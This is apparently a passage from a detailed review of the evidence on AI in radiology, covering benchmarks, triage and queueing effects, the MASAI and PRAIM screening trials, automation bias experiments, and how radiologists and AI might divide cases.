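Tests of the newest models on medical images give mixed results. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (October 2026) compared four models, including one from the GPT-6 family. They scored 0.93 to 0.96 out of 1 on recognising pneumonia in children, but only 0.72 to 0.77 on identifying findings in chest X-rays. In *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis* (2026), the dermatologist Magnus Lynch tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on images of 200 biopsied skin lesions. Each diagnosed about 42% correctly.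 A specialised image network with a 2015 design, which Lynch had adapted to skin images in about 20 minutes, was right for 62%. This suggests that the most capable general model may not be the best reader of medical images, although the test used skin photographs rather than X-rays.

### Models built for radiology

Some companies train report-writing models specifically on radiology. Harrison.ai trained one on about 6.5 million studies, and the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) gives its results on mock versions of the exam that British radiologists take. In the exam's current format, which uses only abnormal X-rays, the best version of the model passed 10 of 16 mock papers, while GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 passed none. The comparison was uneven, though, because the company ran GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off and limited Claude's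 answers to 100 tokens, well under 100 words.

A simpler test in the same report is more relevant to whether AI could clear normal X-rays alone. Models classified each image as normal or abnormal, so guessing would score 50%. Harrison.Rad 1.5 scored 82.8%, while an extended version that did better on the current exam scored only 78.3%. The extended version also did worse on an older exam format with many normal X-rays. The developers attribute this to its tendency to describe details, which loses marks when there is nothing to find. A model can therefore get worse at recognising a normal X-ray while getting better at writing reports. The questions and thresholds differ, so neither version's accuracy is directly comparable with the 99% sensitivity of sorting software, but neither result would justify letting the model clear X-rays alone.

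Judging a whole report is also harder than counting right and wrong labels. Many automatic measures compare the report's wording with that of a radiologist's report. Mall and colleagues describe a neck X-ray for which a model wrote only "Cervical spondylosis", meaning age-related wear. A clinician would have accepted this, but it scored zero on two common measures because it shared no words with the longer reference report. Human reviewers are slower and don't always agree. In a 2025 evaluation by Mass General Brigham and the ACR, reviewers found 65.4% of reports from the previous Harrison model clinically acceptable, compared with 79.6% of those written by radiologists.

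The most favourable result for AI comes from a November 2026 company announcement, Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency*. The company ran its models on 237,905 CT and X-ray examinations that radiologists had already reported without AI. Panels of radiologists then reviewed a random subset of the cases with a finding in the AI draft, the original report or both, without knowing which source the finding came from. Across 100,000 chest X-rays, the models added an average of 43% more confirmed findings for the ten conditions tested. The increase was 57.5% for lung nodules or masses and 46.5% for pneumothorax.

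Mosaic says that its drafts included more findings than the original reports and that clinically significant errors were no more common in the drafts. These are preliminary results from the company that sells the product, and they need independent confirmation. If they are confirmed, radiologists working without AI miss far more than advocates of specialist oversight usually assume. Mosaic still has a radiologist review, edit and sign each draft.

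## What triage, measurement and concurrent reading deliver

An assistant has to be useful as well as harmless, and the CAD programs of the 2000s brought little benefit for their cost. Researchers have tested newer assistive tools more thoroughly, and the results depend heavily on the software's task.

### When reordering the queue saves time

Suppose ten scans are waiting, each takes ten minutes to read, and the last one shows a blood clot in the lung. Without triage, the radiologist opens that scan after 90 minutes. If software moves it to the front, the radiologist opens it at once, and the other nine patients each wait ten minutes longer. If no other scans are waiting, triage saves no time, however accurate the software is.

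Real queues grow and shrink because scans arrive at random. At the FDA, Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms*, modelled a clinic with one radiologist who needs an average of ten minutes per scan. In such a clinic, the average wait without software depends on the share of the time that the radiologist is busy, *ρ*:

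$$\text{average wait} = \text{reading time} \times \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

A radiologist who is busy 30% of the time keeps patients waiting about 4 minutes, so triage can save little time. At 80%, they wait 40 minutes. If one scan in ten shows the disease and the software has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 89%, triage saves patients with the disease an average of about 36 minutes. The few whose disease the software misses would wait about 49 minutes instead of 40, because flagged scans go ahead of theirs. About half of the flagged scans would be false alarms.

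Results from a Chicago hospital fit this model. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, compared 11,252 CT scans for suspected lung clots from before and after the hospital introduced triage software. During working hours, the average time from scan to first report for patients with clots fell from 69 minutes to 47. At nights, weekends and holidays, when fewer scans arrived, it fell from 45 minutes to 42, a difference that could be due to chance. According to the model, having a fourth radiologist on duty during working hours would have nearly eliminated the software's benefit.

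The comparison has weaknesses. The "after" period included the Covid-19 pandemic, and the researchers discarded about a third of the original scans because their records showed a report completed before the scan. Other hospitals have had mixed results with the same kind of software. Thompson and colleagues cite one study with a significant saving of 12 minutes and two with savings of 7 and 8 minutes that could be due to chance. The largest effect was on unexpected clots in scans taken for other reasons. These scans can sit in the routine queue for days. In one study, the median time to a report fell from 7,772 minutes (over five days) to 148, but another found no significant change.

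A review of 38 studies, summarised in *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, found that triage software cut reporting time by 43.7% when it reordered the worklist itself, but by 7.6% when it only showed a notification. The average saving was 20.5 minutes for stroke and 4.3 minutes for bleeding in the brain. In *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist*, flagging suspected brain bleeds was associated with shorter delays for outpatients and inpatients, but the difference was not significant for emergency patients, whose scans radiologists usually read quickly anyway.

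Hospitals may also run several triage tools at once, since the FDA has cleared more than 87. Moving a suspected stroke to the front of the queue delays a suspected lung clot. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) extends the queueing model to estimate such delays as well as the time saved.

### Whether faster reports lead to earlier treatment

A faster report helps a patient only if a later step in their care also happens sooner. The LungIMPACT trial tested this at five English hospital trusts, using chest X-rays requested by family doctors. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analysed 93,326 of these X-rays. On randomly chosen days, the software alerted staff to X-rays it classed as abnormal so that staff could report them first. On the other days, the X-rays stayed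 in their usual order. Readers could see the software's marks on the images every day, so the trial tested only the effect of reordering.

With AI prioritisation, the median time to an X-ray report fell from 47 hours to 34, but patients who had a CT scan still had it a median of 53 days after the X-ray, the same as without prioritisation. Patients with lung cancer were diagnosed after 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Time to treatment and cancer stage did not differ significantly either. Woznitza and colleagues advise hospitals not to use AI prioritisation for these patients.

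The 13 hours were probably lost in the queues for CT scans and appointments. In an earlier, smaller study, members of the same team cut the median time to diagnosis from 63 days to 32 without AI. A radiographer reported each X-ray immediately, and patients with suspicious results were sent for a CT scan the same day. The queues also weaken the argument from speed for letting software report alone. Software could issue a report within minutes, but a patient with a suspicious X-ray would still join the same queue for CT.

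LungIMPACT also recorded how the software and the human readers had classified the X-rays of the 558 people with lung cancer.

| | Software: abnormal | Software: normal |
|---|---|---|
| Reader: abnormal | 450 | 22 |
| Reader: normal | 53 | 33 |

The software called 503 of these X-rays abnormal and the readers 472. If the software had cleared normal X-rays without a reader, 55 people with cancer would have received a normal report, including 22 whose X-rays a reader had called abnormal. The readers called 86 normal, although they had seen the software's marks. So the software missed fewer cancers than the readers, and the two together missed fewer than either alone. But "abnormal" could mean any finding, such as an enlarged heart, and the software also flagged a great many people without cancer.

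Minutes matter more in a stroke, when a clot may block a large brain artery and doctors can remove it through a catheter. Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, studied software that looks for these clots on CT and alerts the stroke team by phone. Four Houston hospitals switched it on one after another, in a largely random order. Among 243 patients, the procedure began 11 minutes sooner after arrival with the software on.

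The proportion of patients who could live independently after 90 days did not differ significantly (42% with the alerts and 32% before), but the trial was too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit. Deaths fell from 31% to 13%, which is hard to attribute to the 11 minutes saved, and the researchers have no clear explanation. The alerts also came with a messaging system for the whole stroke team, and staff knew that colleagues could see how quickly they responded. The trial therefore supports the whole package but can't isolate the effect of the image analysis. Doctors still decided whether to treat, and they could check the scan on their phones.

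Studies without random assignment tend to report larger effects. *Artificial intelligence in transitional care* lists a before-and-after study of the same stroke software in which patients reached the procedure 15 minutes sooner and transfers from smaller hospitals took 37 minutes less. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* describes another before-and-after study, in which patients with brain bleeds spent 10.9 days in hospital before triage software was introduced and 9.6 days after. If such software typically saves about four minutes of reporting time, other changes at the hospital probably explain much of the shorter stay.

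### Measuring a bleed in the brain

Measurement software automates a narrower task. Doctors want to know the volume of a brain bleed because large bleeds have a worse outlook. A common manual method multiplies the bleed's length, width and height and halves the result, so a bleed of 5 by 4 by 3 centimetres is estimated at 30 millilitres. This works well for egg-shaped bleeds but less well for irregular ones. Software can instead outline the bleed on every slice of the scan and calculate the volume from the outlined areas.

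*Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* reports strong agreement between software and radiologists on the volume of bleeds in emergency patients. The software also finished about 59 minutes sooner. Measuring a bleed does not take an hour, so most of that gap was presumably the wait for a radiologist, and the time saved on the measurement itself would be much smaller.

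A radiologist can catch a large error by checking the outline or using the manual formula. If the software reports 15 millilitres for the bleed in the example, it has probably outlined only half of it. An error of 3 millilitres would be much harder to notice, though it could matter if the bleed is close to a threshold for treatment. Even a perfect measurement would not replace the radiologist's search for other problems, such as a skull fracture beside the bleed. The same applies to software that measures dogs' hearts.

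### The Swedish MASAI trial

The best evidence for AI assistance comes from breast screening in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

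In the AI group, software scored each woman's mammograms from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also supported the radiologists' decisions during the reading, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. About 90% of the examinations went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports a 44.2% reduction in readings compared with double reading, and also gives the detection rates in the first row of this table.

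| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. They include cancers the readers missed and cancers that grew quickly afterwards. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the plausible range runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers set out to show that AI support would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and they succeeded. AusDoc's headline that AI "cuts" interval cancers by 12% overstates the evidence, as does the phrase "fewer missed cancer cases" in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

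Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but that group had only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would not have caused symptoms within two years. Radiologists would have found some of them at the next screening, so finding them earlier was useful, but others might never have caused harm. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large or advanced ones (38 against 48), though these differences could be due to chance.

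MASAI gives good grounds for replacing the second reader on most mammograms. A radiologist read every mammogram, including those with the lowest scores, so the trial didn't test removing the first reader. It also didn't separate the effect of sorting the mammograms from the effect of the support during reading.

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to testing the software alone. Two radiologists assessed the same mammograms as the software without seeing its results. The software alone detected 0.98 times as many cancers as the two radiologists, with a plausible range of 0.93 to 1.04. But radiologists then discussed the suspicious mammograms in a conference before recalling anyone. The result supports letting software choose which mammograms need a radiologist, which is close to normal-only autonomy, more than letting it make the final decision.

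A benefit seen in a trial may also not carry over to routine practice. CAD matched a second reader in the 2008 trial but brought no such benefit in American clinics. Newer software has done better in routine use so far. After Denmark's screening programme introduced AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women and the false-positive rate fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, though other changes over the same period may have contributed.

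### The German PRAIM study

PRAIM, which Vara cites to support its certification for clearing mammograms without a radiologist, is the largest test of AI in routine screening. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed data from 461,818 women at 12 German sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each could use either Vara's viewer or an ordinary one. An examination counted in the AI group if at least one radiologist used Vara's viewer for the report.

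Before anyone read the mammograms, Vara's software tagged the least suspicious examinations, 56.7% of the total, as "normal" in the worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it provided a "safety net". The radiologist first read these examinations without any marks. If the radiologist found nothing suspicious, an alert showed where to look again, and the radiologist could accept or reject the suggestion. The remaining examinations had neither a tag nor an alert.

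After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the group without AI, an increase of 17.6%. They called back slightly fewer women in the AI group, 37.4 per 1,000 against 38.3.

PRAIM was a non-randomized, observational study of the introduction of a certified product into everyday screening. Radiologists could choose which viewer to use for each examination. Some read the examinations tagged "normal" in Vara's viewer and then switched to the ordinary one for the rest, partly because Vara's viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together. As a result, the comparison group contained more of the suspicious mammograms.

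Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis. They gave more weight to examinations that were about equally likely to fall into either group, based on the radiologists involved and the software's tag. Before this adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, a difference of about 8%. An upward adjustment makes sense because the AI group had easier mammograms to begin with, and the result held up in several checks. Still, more than half of the reported gain depends on the adjustment. Femtech Insider notes that Stefan Bunk, the second author, is a co-founder of Vara.

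The safety net's results are strong evidence for using the software as a second reader. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts, accepted 1,077 and found 204 cancers in examinations they had first read as normal.

The "normal" tags are more relevant to whether AI could replace the human reader. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations with that tag, or about one in 7,700. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged examinations, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15% lower. If two readers each spent the study's average of 39 seconds on every tagged examination, their combined reading time would be about 168 hours per cancer found.

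That calculation favours normal-only autonomy, but it counts only detected cancers. Radiologists who saw the "normal" tag may have looked less carefully (automation bias). In the comparison group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the software also classed as normal, nearly twice the rate in the tagged group. The numbers are small and the groups differed in other ways, so the tag may not explain the difference. At the comparison group's rate, leaving the tagged examinations unread would have missed about 36 cancers instead of 20. Follow-up over two to three years should show how many cancers both the software and the radiologists missed.

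The higher detection rate in the calculation also comes mainly from the safety net, which works just as well if radiologists read every examination. If radiologists stopped reading the tagged examinations, they would save time but find no additional cancers. They already read these examinations faster than the others, in 39 seconds on average against 67. Based on those times, a 56.7% cut in readings would save a little under half of their reading time.

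### The cost of false alerts

Better detection does not always make reading faster. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a test in which AI raised radiologists' sensitivity from 83% to 86% and specificity from 77% to 79%, but reading an examination still took them nearly two and a half minutes. Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist and former president of the RSNA, told Imaging Technology News in *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection and triage software can even slow radiologists down, because they must work out which of its findings are false.

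In LungIMPACT, the software and the radiology report disagreed on 28,261 X-rays, 30% of the total. Expert readers reviewed 26,505 of these and found nothing to act on in 21,511, or 81%. Among the disputed X-rays, they rejected 5,783 of the software's 7,089 nodule findings. Readers in the trial said they could dismiss most false findings quickly, but Woznitza and colleagues worry that frequent false alarms could make readers stop trusting the software and ignore a real finding.

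In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, a study from a Singapore hospital, Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026) had eight radiologists report 1,054 chest X-rays without AI and then again with AI that sorted the worklist and drafted the reports. The median time per report fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds, even though the radiologists removed at least one of the software's findings from 47% of the X-rays.

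Some of that gain may come from the design, since the AI session always came second and reused the same X-rays after only four weeks. Triage can't explain most of it, because even normal X-rays, which the software put at the back of the queue, were ready much sooner. Drafting probably helped more, but radiologists finished the normal X-rays in a median of 12 seconds, which leaves little time to search the whole image. If they accepted those drafts after a glance, the hospital was already relying on the software to recognise a normal X-ray.

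False alerts from PRAIM's safety net took little of radiologists' time because most mammograms triggered no alert, and one appeared only when the radiologist had found nothing. Radiologists saw about 11 alerts for each additional cancer they found. Examinations in the safety net took a median of 99 seconds, compared with 30 for those with neither a tag nor an alert. If each alert added those 69 seconds, radiologists spent about 13 minutes on alerts for each additional cancer.

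## Whether the specialist catches the AI's errors

In MASAI and PRAIM, radiologists found more breast cancers with AI than without it. These averages don't measure how often radiologists corrected the software when it was wrong, and the case for specialist oversight depends on those corrections. The earlier example of missed lung nodules used an invented rate, with the radiologist correcting three misses in four. To estimate a real rate, researchers give radiologists AI output with known errors and count how many they correct.

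### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with help from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. In fact, the researchers had chosen its suggestions. Its suggestion for each mammogram was a BI-RADS category, a standard grade that helps doctors decide what to do next. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

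| Readers' experience | Number of readers | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers misread more than half of the mammograms that the AI had mislabelled, even though they had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Inexperienced readers were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. Readers at every level were equally likely to follow one that was too low, according to *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*. Two professional societies and the German health ministry funded the experiment.

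Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the table compares good advice with bad advice and doesn't show how the same readers would have done with none. They would presumably have misgraded some of those 12 mammograms anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the system was simulated. A real product that was wrong 30% of the time would probably lose its users' trust within weeks.

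### Cancers that the software did not mark

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, avoided both problems by using Lunit's commercial software and having the readers work without it first. Ten readers from England's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, assessed 60 mammograms. Six weeks later they assessed them again with the software's marks on the screen. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the software missed and 14 women without cancer whose mammograms it marked as suspicious.

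Of the cancers that the software missed, the median reader found 71% without the software and 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that readers fixed their gaze on slightly fewer points per second in these cases, 0.44 against 0.47. This drop is only about 6%, so a less thorough search probably explains just part of the lost sensitivity. Readers may also have seen some of the cancers and dismissed them because the software had marked nothing.

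With false marks, however, readers' accuracy improved. They correctly called 39% of the falsely marked mammograms normal, up from 21% when they read the same images without AI. Each mark came with a suspicion score, and a low score may have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram with three marks, scored 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall this woman when they read without AI, but only two did with it.

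Hall (2026) notes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the test had few normal mammograms that the software had correctly left unmarked, and that the readers had little practice with AI. The software's errors were also far more common than in a clinic. But the result can be adjusted for a lower error rate. Suppose 100 women have breast cancer and the software misses 10 of them. At the rates Taib and colleagues found, a radiologist reading alone would find about seven of those 10, and a radiologist using the software would find about four. To make up for that difference, the software's marks would have to help the radiologist find at least three more cancers among the other 90 women. Results from MASAI and PRAIM suggest that they do so in screening.

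If nobody read the mammograms that the software called normal, all 10 cancers would go unreported. A specialist prone to automation bias still catches about four in ten, though this is well short of three in four. Similarly, readers in routine care in LungIMPACT classed as abnormal 40% of the lung cancer X-rays that the software had missed, although they may have been reacting to something other than the tumour.

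Experience seems to protect readers better against false marks than against missing ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, weak bulges in an artery wall, on 20 brain scans with and without AI. Where the software had marked a harmless vessel, inexperienced readers' "unremarkable" ratings fell from 19 of 30 without AI to 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers' ratings fell from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers' stayed at 19. The groups were very small, but the pattern fits the two mammography experiments, in which even very experienced readers did badly when the software's result was falsely reassuring. Missed disease is also the main danger of letting software clear studies alone.

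### Radiologists who discount the AI

In the largest experiment, radiologists showed the opposite fault and relied too little on the AI. Agarwal and colleagues had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI model's estimates of how likely each abnormality was. Five experienced chest radiologists set the reference standard. The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the participants, so most of them would have done better by copying it. When shown the AI's estimates, they moved their own about 18% of the way towards them, but on average became no more accurate.

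That average combined gains and losses. Radiologists did better with AI when it rated an abnormality as very unlikely, and worse when its estimate was uncertain. They also did better with it if they had been unsure themselves, and worse if they had been confident that nothing was wrong.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who weighs both opinions correctly. Let *L* be how many times more likely the AI's output is when the disease is present than when it is absent. A simplified version of their model is:

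$$\text{odds with AI} = (\text{odds without AI})^{d} \times L^{\,b}$$

A perfect reasoner has *b* = *d* = 1. The radiologists' *d* was close to 1 but their *b* was lower, so they gave the AI too little weight. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of pneumonia (odds of 1 to 4) and the AI's output has an *L* of 4. The correct new odds are 1 to 1, or 50%. With a *b* of 0.5, the radiologist gets to only 33%, which is too low but closer to the correct answer than 20%.

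The second mistake does more harm. If the radiologist's estimate and the AI's output are both based on the same faint shadow, the radiologist's 20% already reflects most of the information in the output. Suppose the output should multiply the odds by only 1.5. The correct estimate is then 27%, but a radiologist who treats the output as fresh evidence still arrives at 33%. A radiologist can therefore trust the AI too little in general and still move too far towards it in a particular case.

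Dratsch's readers followed the software more readily than Agarwal's did, and the ten correct suggestions they had just seen in a row may account for much of the difference. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which describes a separate experiment with AI advice in words instead of probabilities, also found that people gave the AI too little weight, but its estimates suggest that they gave more weight to an AI they believed to be accurate. The Dratsch and Agarwal experiments also measured different things, since Dratsch counted answers to planted errors and Agarwal estimated a tendency across all cases.

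In hospitals, radiologists' trust in AI can change over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 117,063 CT scans for suspected lung clots, read by 389 radiologists, as a large American health system introduced detection software. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the software flagged in the first year, but 12% by the second. The data fit with radiologists having learned that the software was usually right, but also with their having checked its findings less carefully.

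Agreement between radiologists and the software doesn't by itself show whether radiologists catch its errors. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite average figures for such software of 88% sensitivity and 86% specificity. If one scan in ten showed a clot, software with those averages would flag 88 real clots and 126 false ones in every 1,000 scans. Radiologists who rejected only 12% of the flags would then accept about 100 false alarms. The hospital's product may be much more accurate, in which case a 12% rejection rate could be about right. Death rates stayed roughly the same after the software was introduced, which is reassuring, but they are too crude a measure to detect a modest number of wrong diagnoses.

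Radiologists also differed from one another. Even after five years, some rejected half of the flagged clots while others accepted nearly all. Hospitals can't easily tell which radiologists will benefit from AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2024 reanalysis of their data by Yu and colleagues, who found that neither a radiologist's characteristics nor their accuracy without AI predicted how much AI would help.

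### When the pair does better

Combining the specialist and AI does help in many tests. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes one in which 61 readers assessed 360 prostate MRI examinations. AI raised their sensitivity for significant cancers from 94.3% to 96.8% and their specificity from 46.7% to 50.1%. RSNA reports that 12 radiologists were more accurate overall on 150 mammograms with AI support, though their average sensitivity and specificity did not clearly change.

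Whether specialists catch the AI's errors depends heavily on the software. The same review cites a chest X-ray study in which a more accurate AI model improved radiologists' results but also made them more likely to accept its suggestions. In a randomised experiment, deliberately biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 9 to 11 percentage points compared with working alone. So if a good product gets worse after an update, the people who have learned to rely on it may struggle to notice.

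A study at Northwell Health in New York suggests how much detection could improve if radiologists accepted all of an AI's correct findings and rejected its errors. An Aidoc program analysed 3,856 CT scans of brain arteries during routine care, but radiologists never saw its results. Russo reports in *AI catches aneurysms hiding in brain scans* that the program found 55 aneurysms missing from the radiologists' reports and missed 30 that they had found. Adding all 55 would have raised the number detected by 39%. But the program's extra findings also included 46 false alarms, which specialist neuroradiologists separated from the real aneurysms for the study. Nobody tested whether the original radiologists would have done this correctly during their ordinary work.

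### Editing a draft

A radiologist who edits an AI draft starts from a complete answer, which may be harder to question than a box on an image. Even Aidoc (2026), which makes drafting software, lists automation bias among the known risks of generative AI in reporting.

In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested their own model, Janus-Pro-CXR, at three Chinese hospitals. They randomly assigned 20 junior radiologists, with one to three years' experience, to write reports alone or to edit the model's drafts. For each of 296 patients, one radiologist from each group wrote a report, and a senior radiologist then checked and finalised the result. Five experienced radiologists scored the juniors' reports from 1 to 5.

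| | Without AI | With AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Report quality | 4.12 | 4.36 |
| Agreement score | 4.14 | 4.30 |
| Average time per report | 147.6 seconds | 120.6 seconds |

The edited drafts were a little better and 18% faster to produce, but these averages don't show how many of the model's mistakes the juniors corrected. One worrying result is that juniors with AI diagnosed pneumonia in 52.4% of patients, against 36.1% without it. Both groups read the same X-rays, so about 48 more patients got the diagnosis only because of who read the image and how. Bai and colleagues suggest that AI made the juniors more confident, for example by turning "possible bilateral bronchitis" into "bilateral bronchitis". Greater confidence is an improvement only if the diagnoses were correct. The reference standard was the final report, which the senior radiologist wrote after seeing the juniors' versions,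 so it isn't an independent check on who was right.

American results come from more experienced readers. HealthDay's *Generative AI Model for Draft Radiological Reporting Improves Documentation Efficiency* (2025) reports that Huang and his colleagues at Northwestern University had reviewers compare 800 studies and found no difference in accuracy between reports written with and without AI drafts. Several of the researchers had applied for patents. AuntMinnie's *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* reports that the same group later estimated that drafts saved 5.7 minutes per CT report with no change in the rate of addenda, the corrections radiologists attach to finished reports. But radiologists write an addendum only when somebody notices a problem, so the rate excludes errors that everyone overlooked.

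Aidoc published the largest comparison on 30 November 2026, for First Read, a drafting product still under investigation. Radiologists specialising in the relevant part of the body scored reports from more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays without knowing which ones had involved First Read. The rate of discrepancies they considered likely to matter clinically fell from 4.4% without the software to 2.4% with it on CT, and from 4.8% to 3.3% on chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026).

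If these preliminary figures hold up, a radiologist using First Read makes about 20 fewer important errors per 1,000 CT scans. The figures come from Aidoc, which sells the product, and they don't show what happened when a draft was wrong. The overall improvement could mean that radiologists fixed nearly every bad draft, or that good drafts prevented so many human errors that a few uncorrected AI errors barely affected the total. The case for specialist oversight depends on the first explanation. Aidoc could help show which is right by publishing separate results for cases in which the original draft contained a serious error.

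### Deferring too much or overriding too much

These experiments leave the specialist in an awkward position. A radiologist who always accepts the AI's answer adds a signature and little else. One who often overrides it may replace right answers with wrong ones. Suppose the AI gets a share *e* of cases wrong, the specialist corrects a share *c* of those errors, and the specialist spoils a share *w* of the AI's right answers. The pair is more accurate than the AI alone only if:

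$$c \times e > w \times (1 - e)$$

If the AI gets 10 of 100 cases wrong and the specialist corrects 40% of those errors, the specialist adds four right answers. Wrongly overruling the AI on four of the other 90 cases would cancel that gain. If the AI gets only 1 case in 100 wrong and the specialist still corrects 40% of errors, wrongly overruling about one right answer in 250 would cancel the gain. The specialist therefore has to be more careful about overruling a more accurate AI, but Agarwal's results suggest that people have trouble telling when to overrule it.

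In the test by Khoobi and colleagues, the readers' edits, on balance, made the AI's drafts less accurate. In the Janus-Pro-CXR study, human edits appear to have helped. A majority of the reviewers preferred the model's unedited reports to the unassisted juniors' reports in 30.4% of cases, and preferred the edited ones in 54.3%. A likely reason for the different results is that Khoobi's software was better than the people editing its drafts, while Janus-Pro-CXR was worse than its editors.

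The formula counts all errors equally, which favours the AI. An unnecessary follow-up scan usually does less harm than a missed cancer, so a specialist who adds several false alarms for each cancer found may still be worth having.

### Remedies and how well they have worked

The simplest remedy is to have radiologists form an opinion before they see the AI's output. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane calls this "the cheapest available protection" against anchoring on someone else's answer. It addresses the problem Taib and colleagues found, because readers who haven't seen the output can't be reassured by a lack of marks. PRAIM's safety net worked in this order and helped radiologists find more cancers.

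However, reading first does not teach people to combine two opinions. Agarwal and colleagues had 35 of their radiologists assess every X-ray before seeing the AI's estimate, and used those readings in the analysis that revealed the weighting mistakes. *The Impact of AI on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes trainees who read mammograms and then reassessed them with AI. They sometimes changed a grade because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than themselves. The most useful test would compare reading first with concurrent reading on the same planted errors, but none of these studies did that.

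Dratsch proposed showing how confident the AI is, teaching users how it reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions, but evidence on related measures is discouraging. Radiologists in Agarwal's study saw the AI's probabilities and did worse when those probabilities were uncertain. In the experiment with biased predictions, adding explanations did not undo the harm. Agarwal and colleagues also offered some participants a bonus for accuracy, which had no significant effect, though a bonus is a weak substitute for responsibility for a real patient.

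Fewer prompts would save time. In Taib's test, readers took a median of 25 seconds over a mammogram with no prompts and 34 seconds over one with four or more. The researchers want developers to reduce missed cancers without adding prompts. That would require a better program, because the obvious way to make any given program miss fewer cancers is to lower its threshold, which adds prompts.

### Dividing the cases

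Pranav Rajpurkar, one of Agarwal's co-authors, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argue that radiologists and AI should stop working on the same task at the same time. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) sets out their three models:

- AI goes first, for example by summarising the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the images.
- The radiologist interprets the images first, and AI writes the report and suggests follow-up.
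- AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the two share the rest.

The first two keep a specialist on every study and limit the AI to work that is less likely to sway the interpretation, although a misleading summary could still do so. The third includes letting the AI report on its own, but only on normal studies. Rajpurkar and Topol think a hospital might use different models at different times. For example, the AI could go first on overnight chest X-rays, and the radiologist could go first when teaching trainees. They call for pilot programmes to test accuracy, efficiency and patient outcomes.

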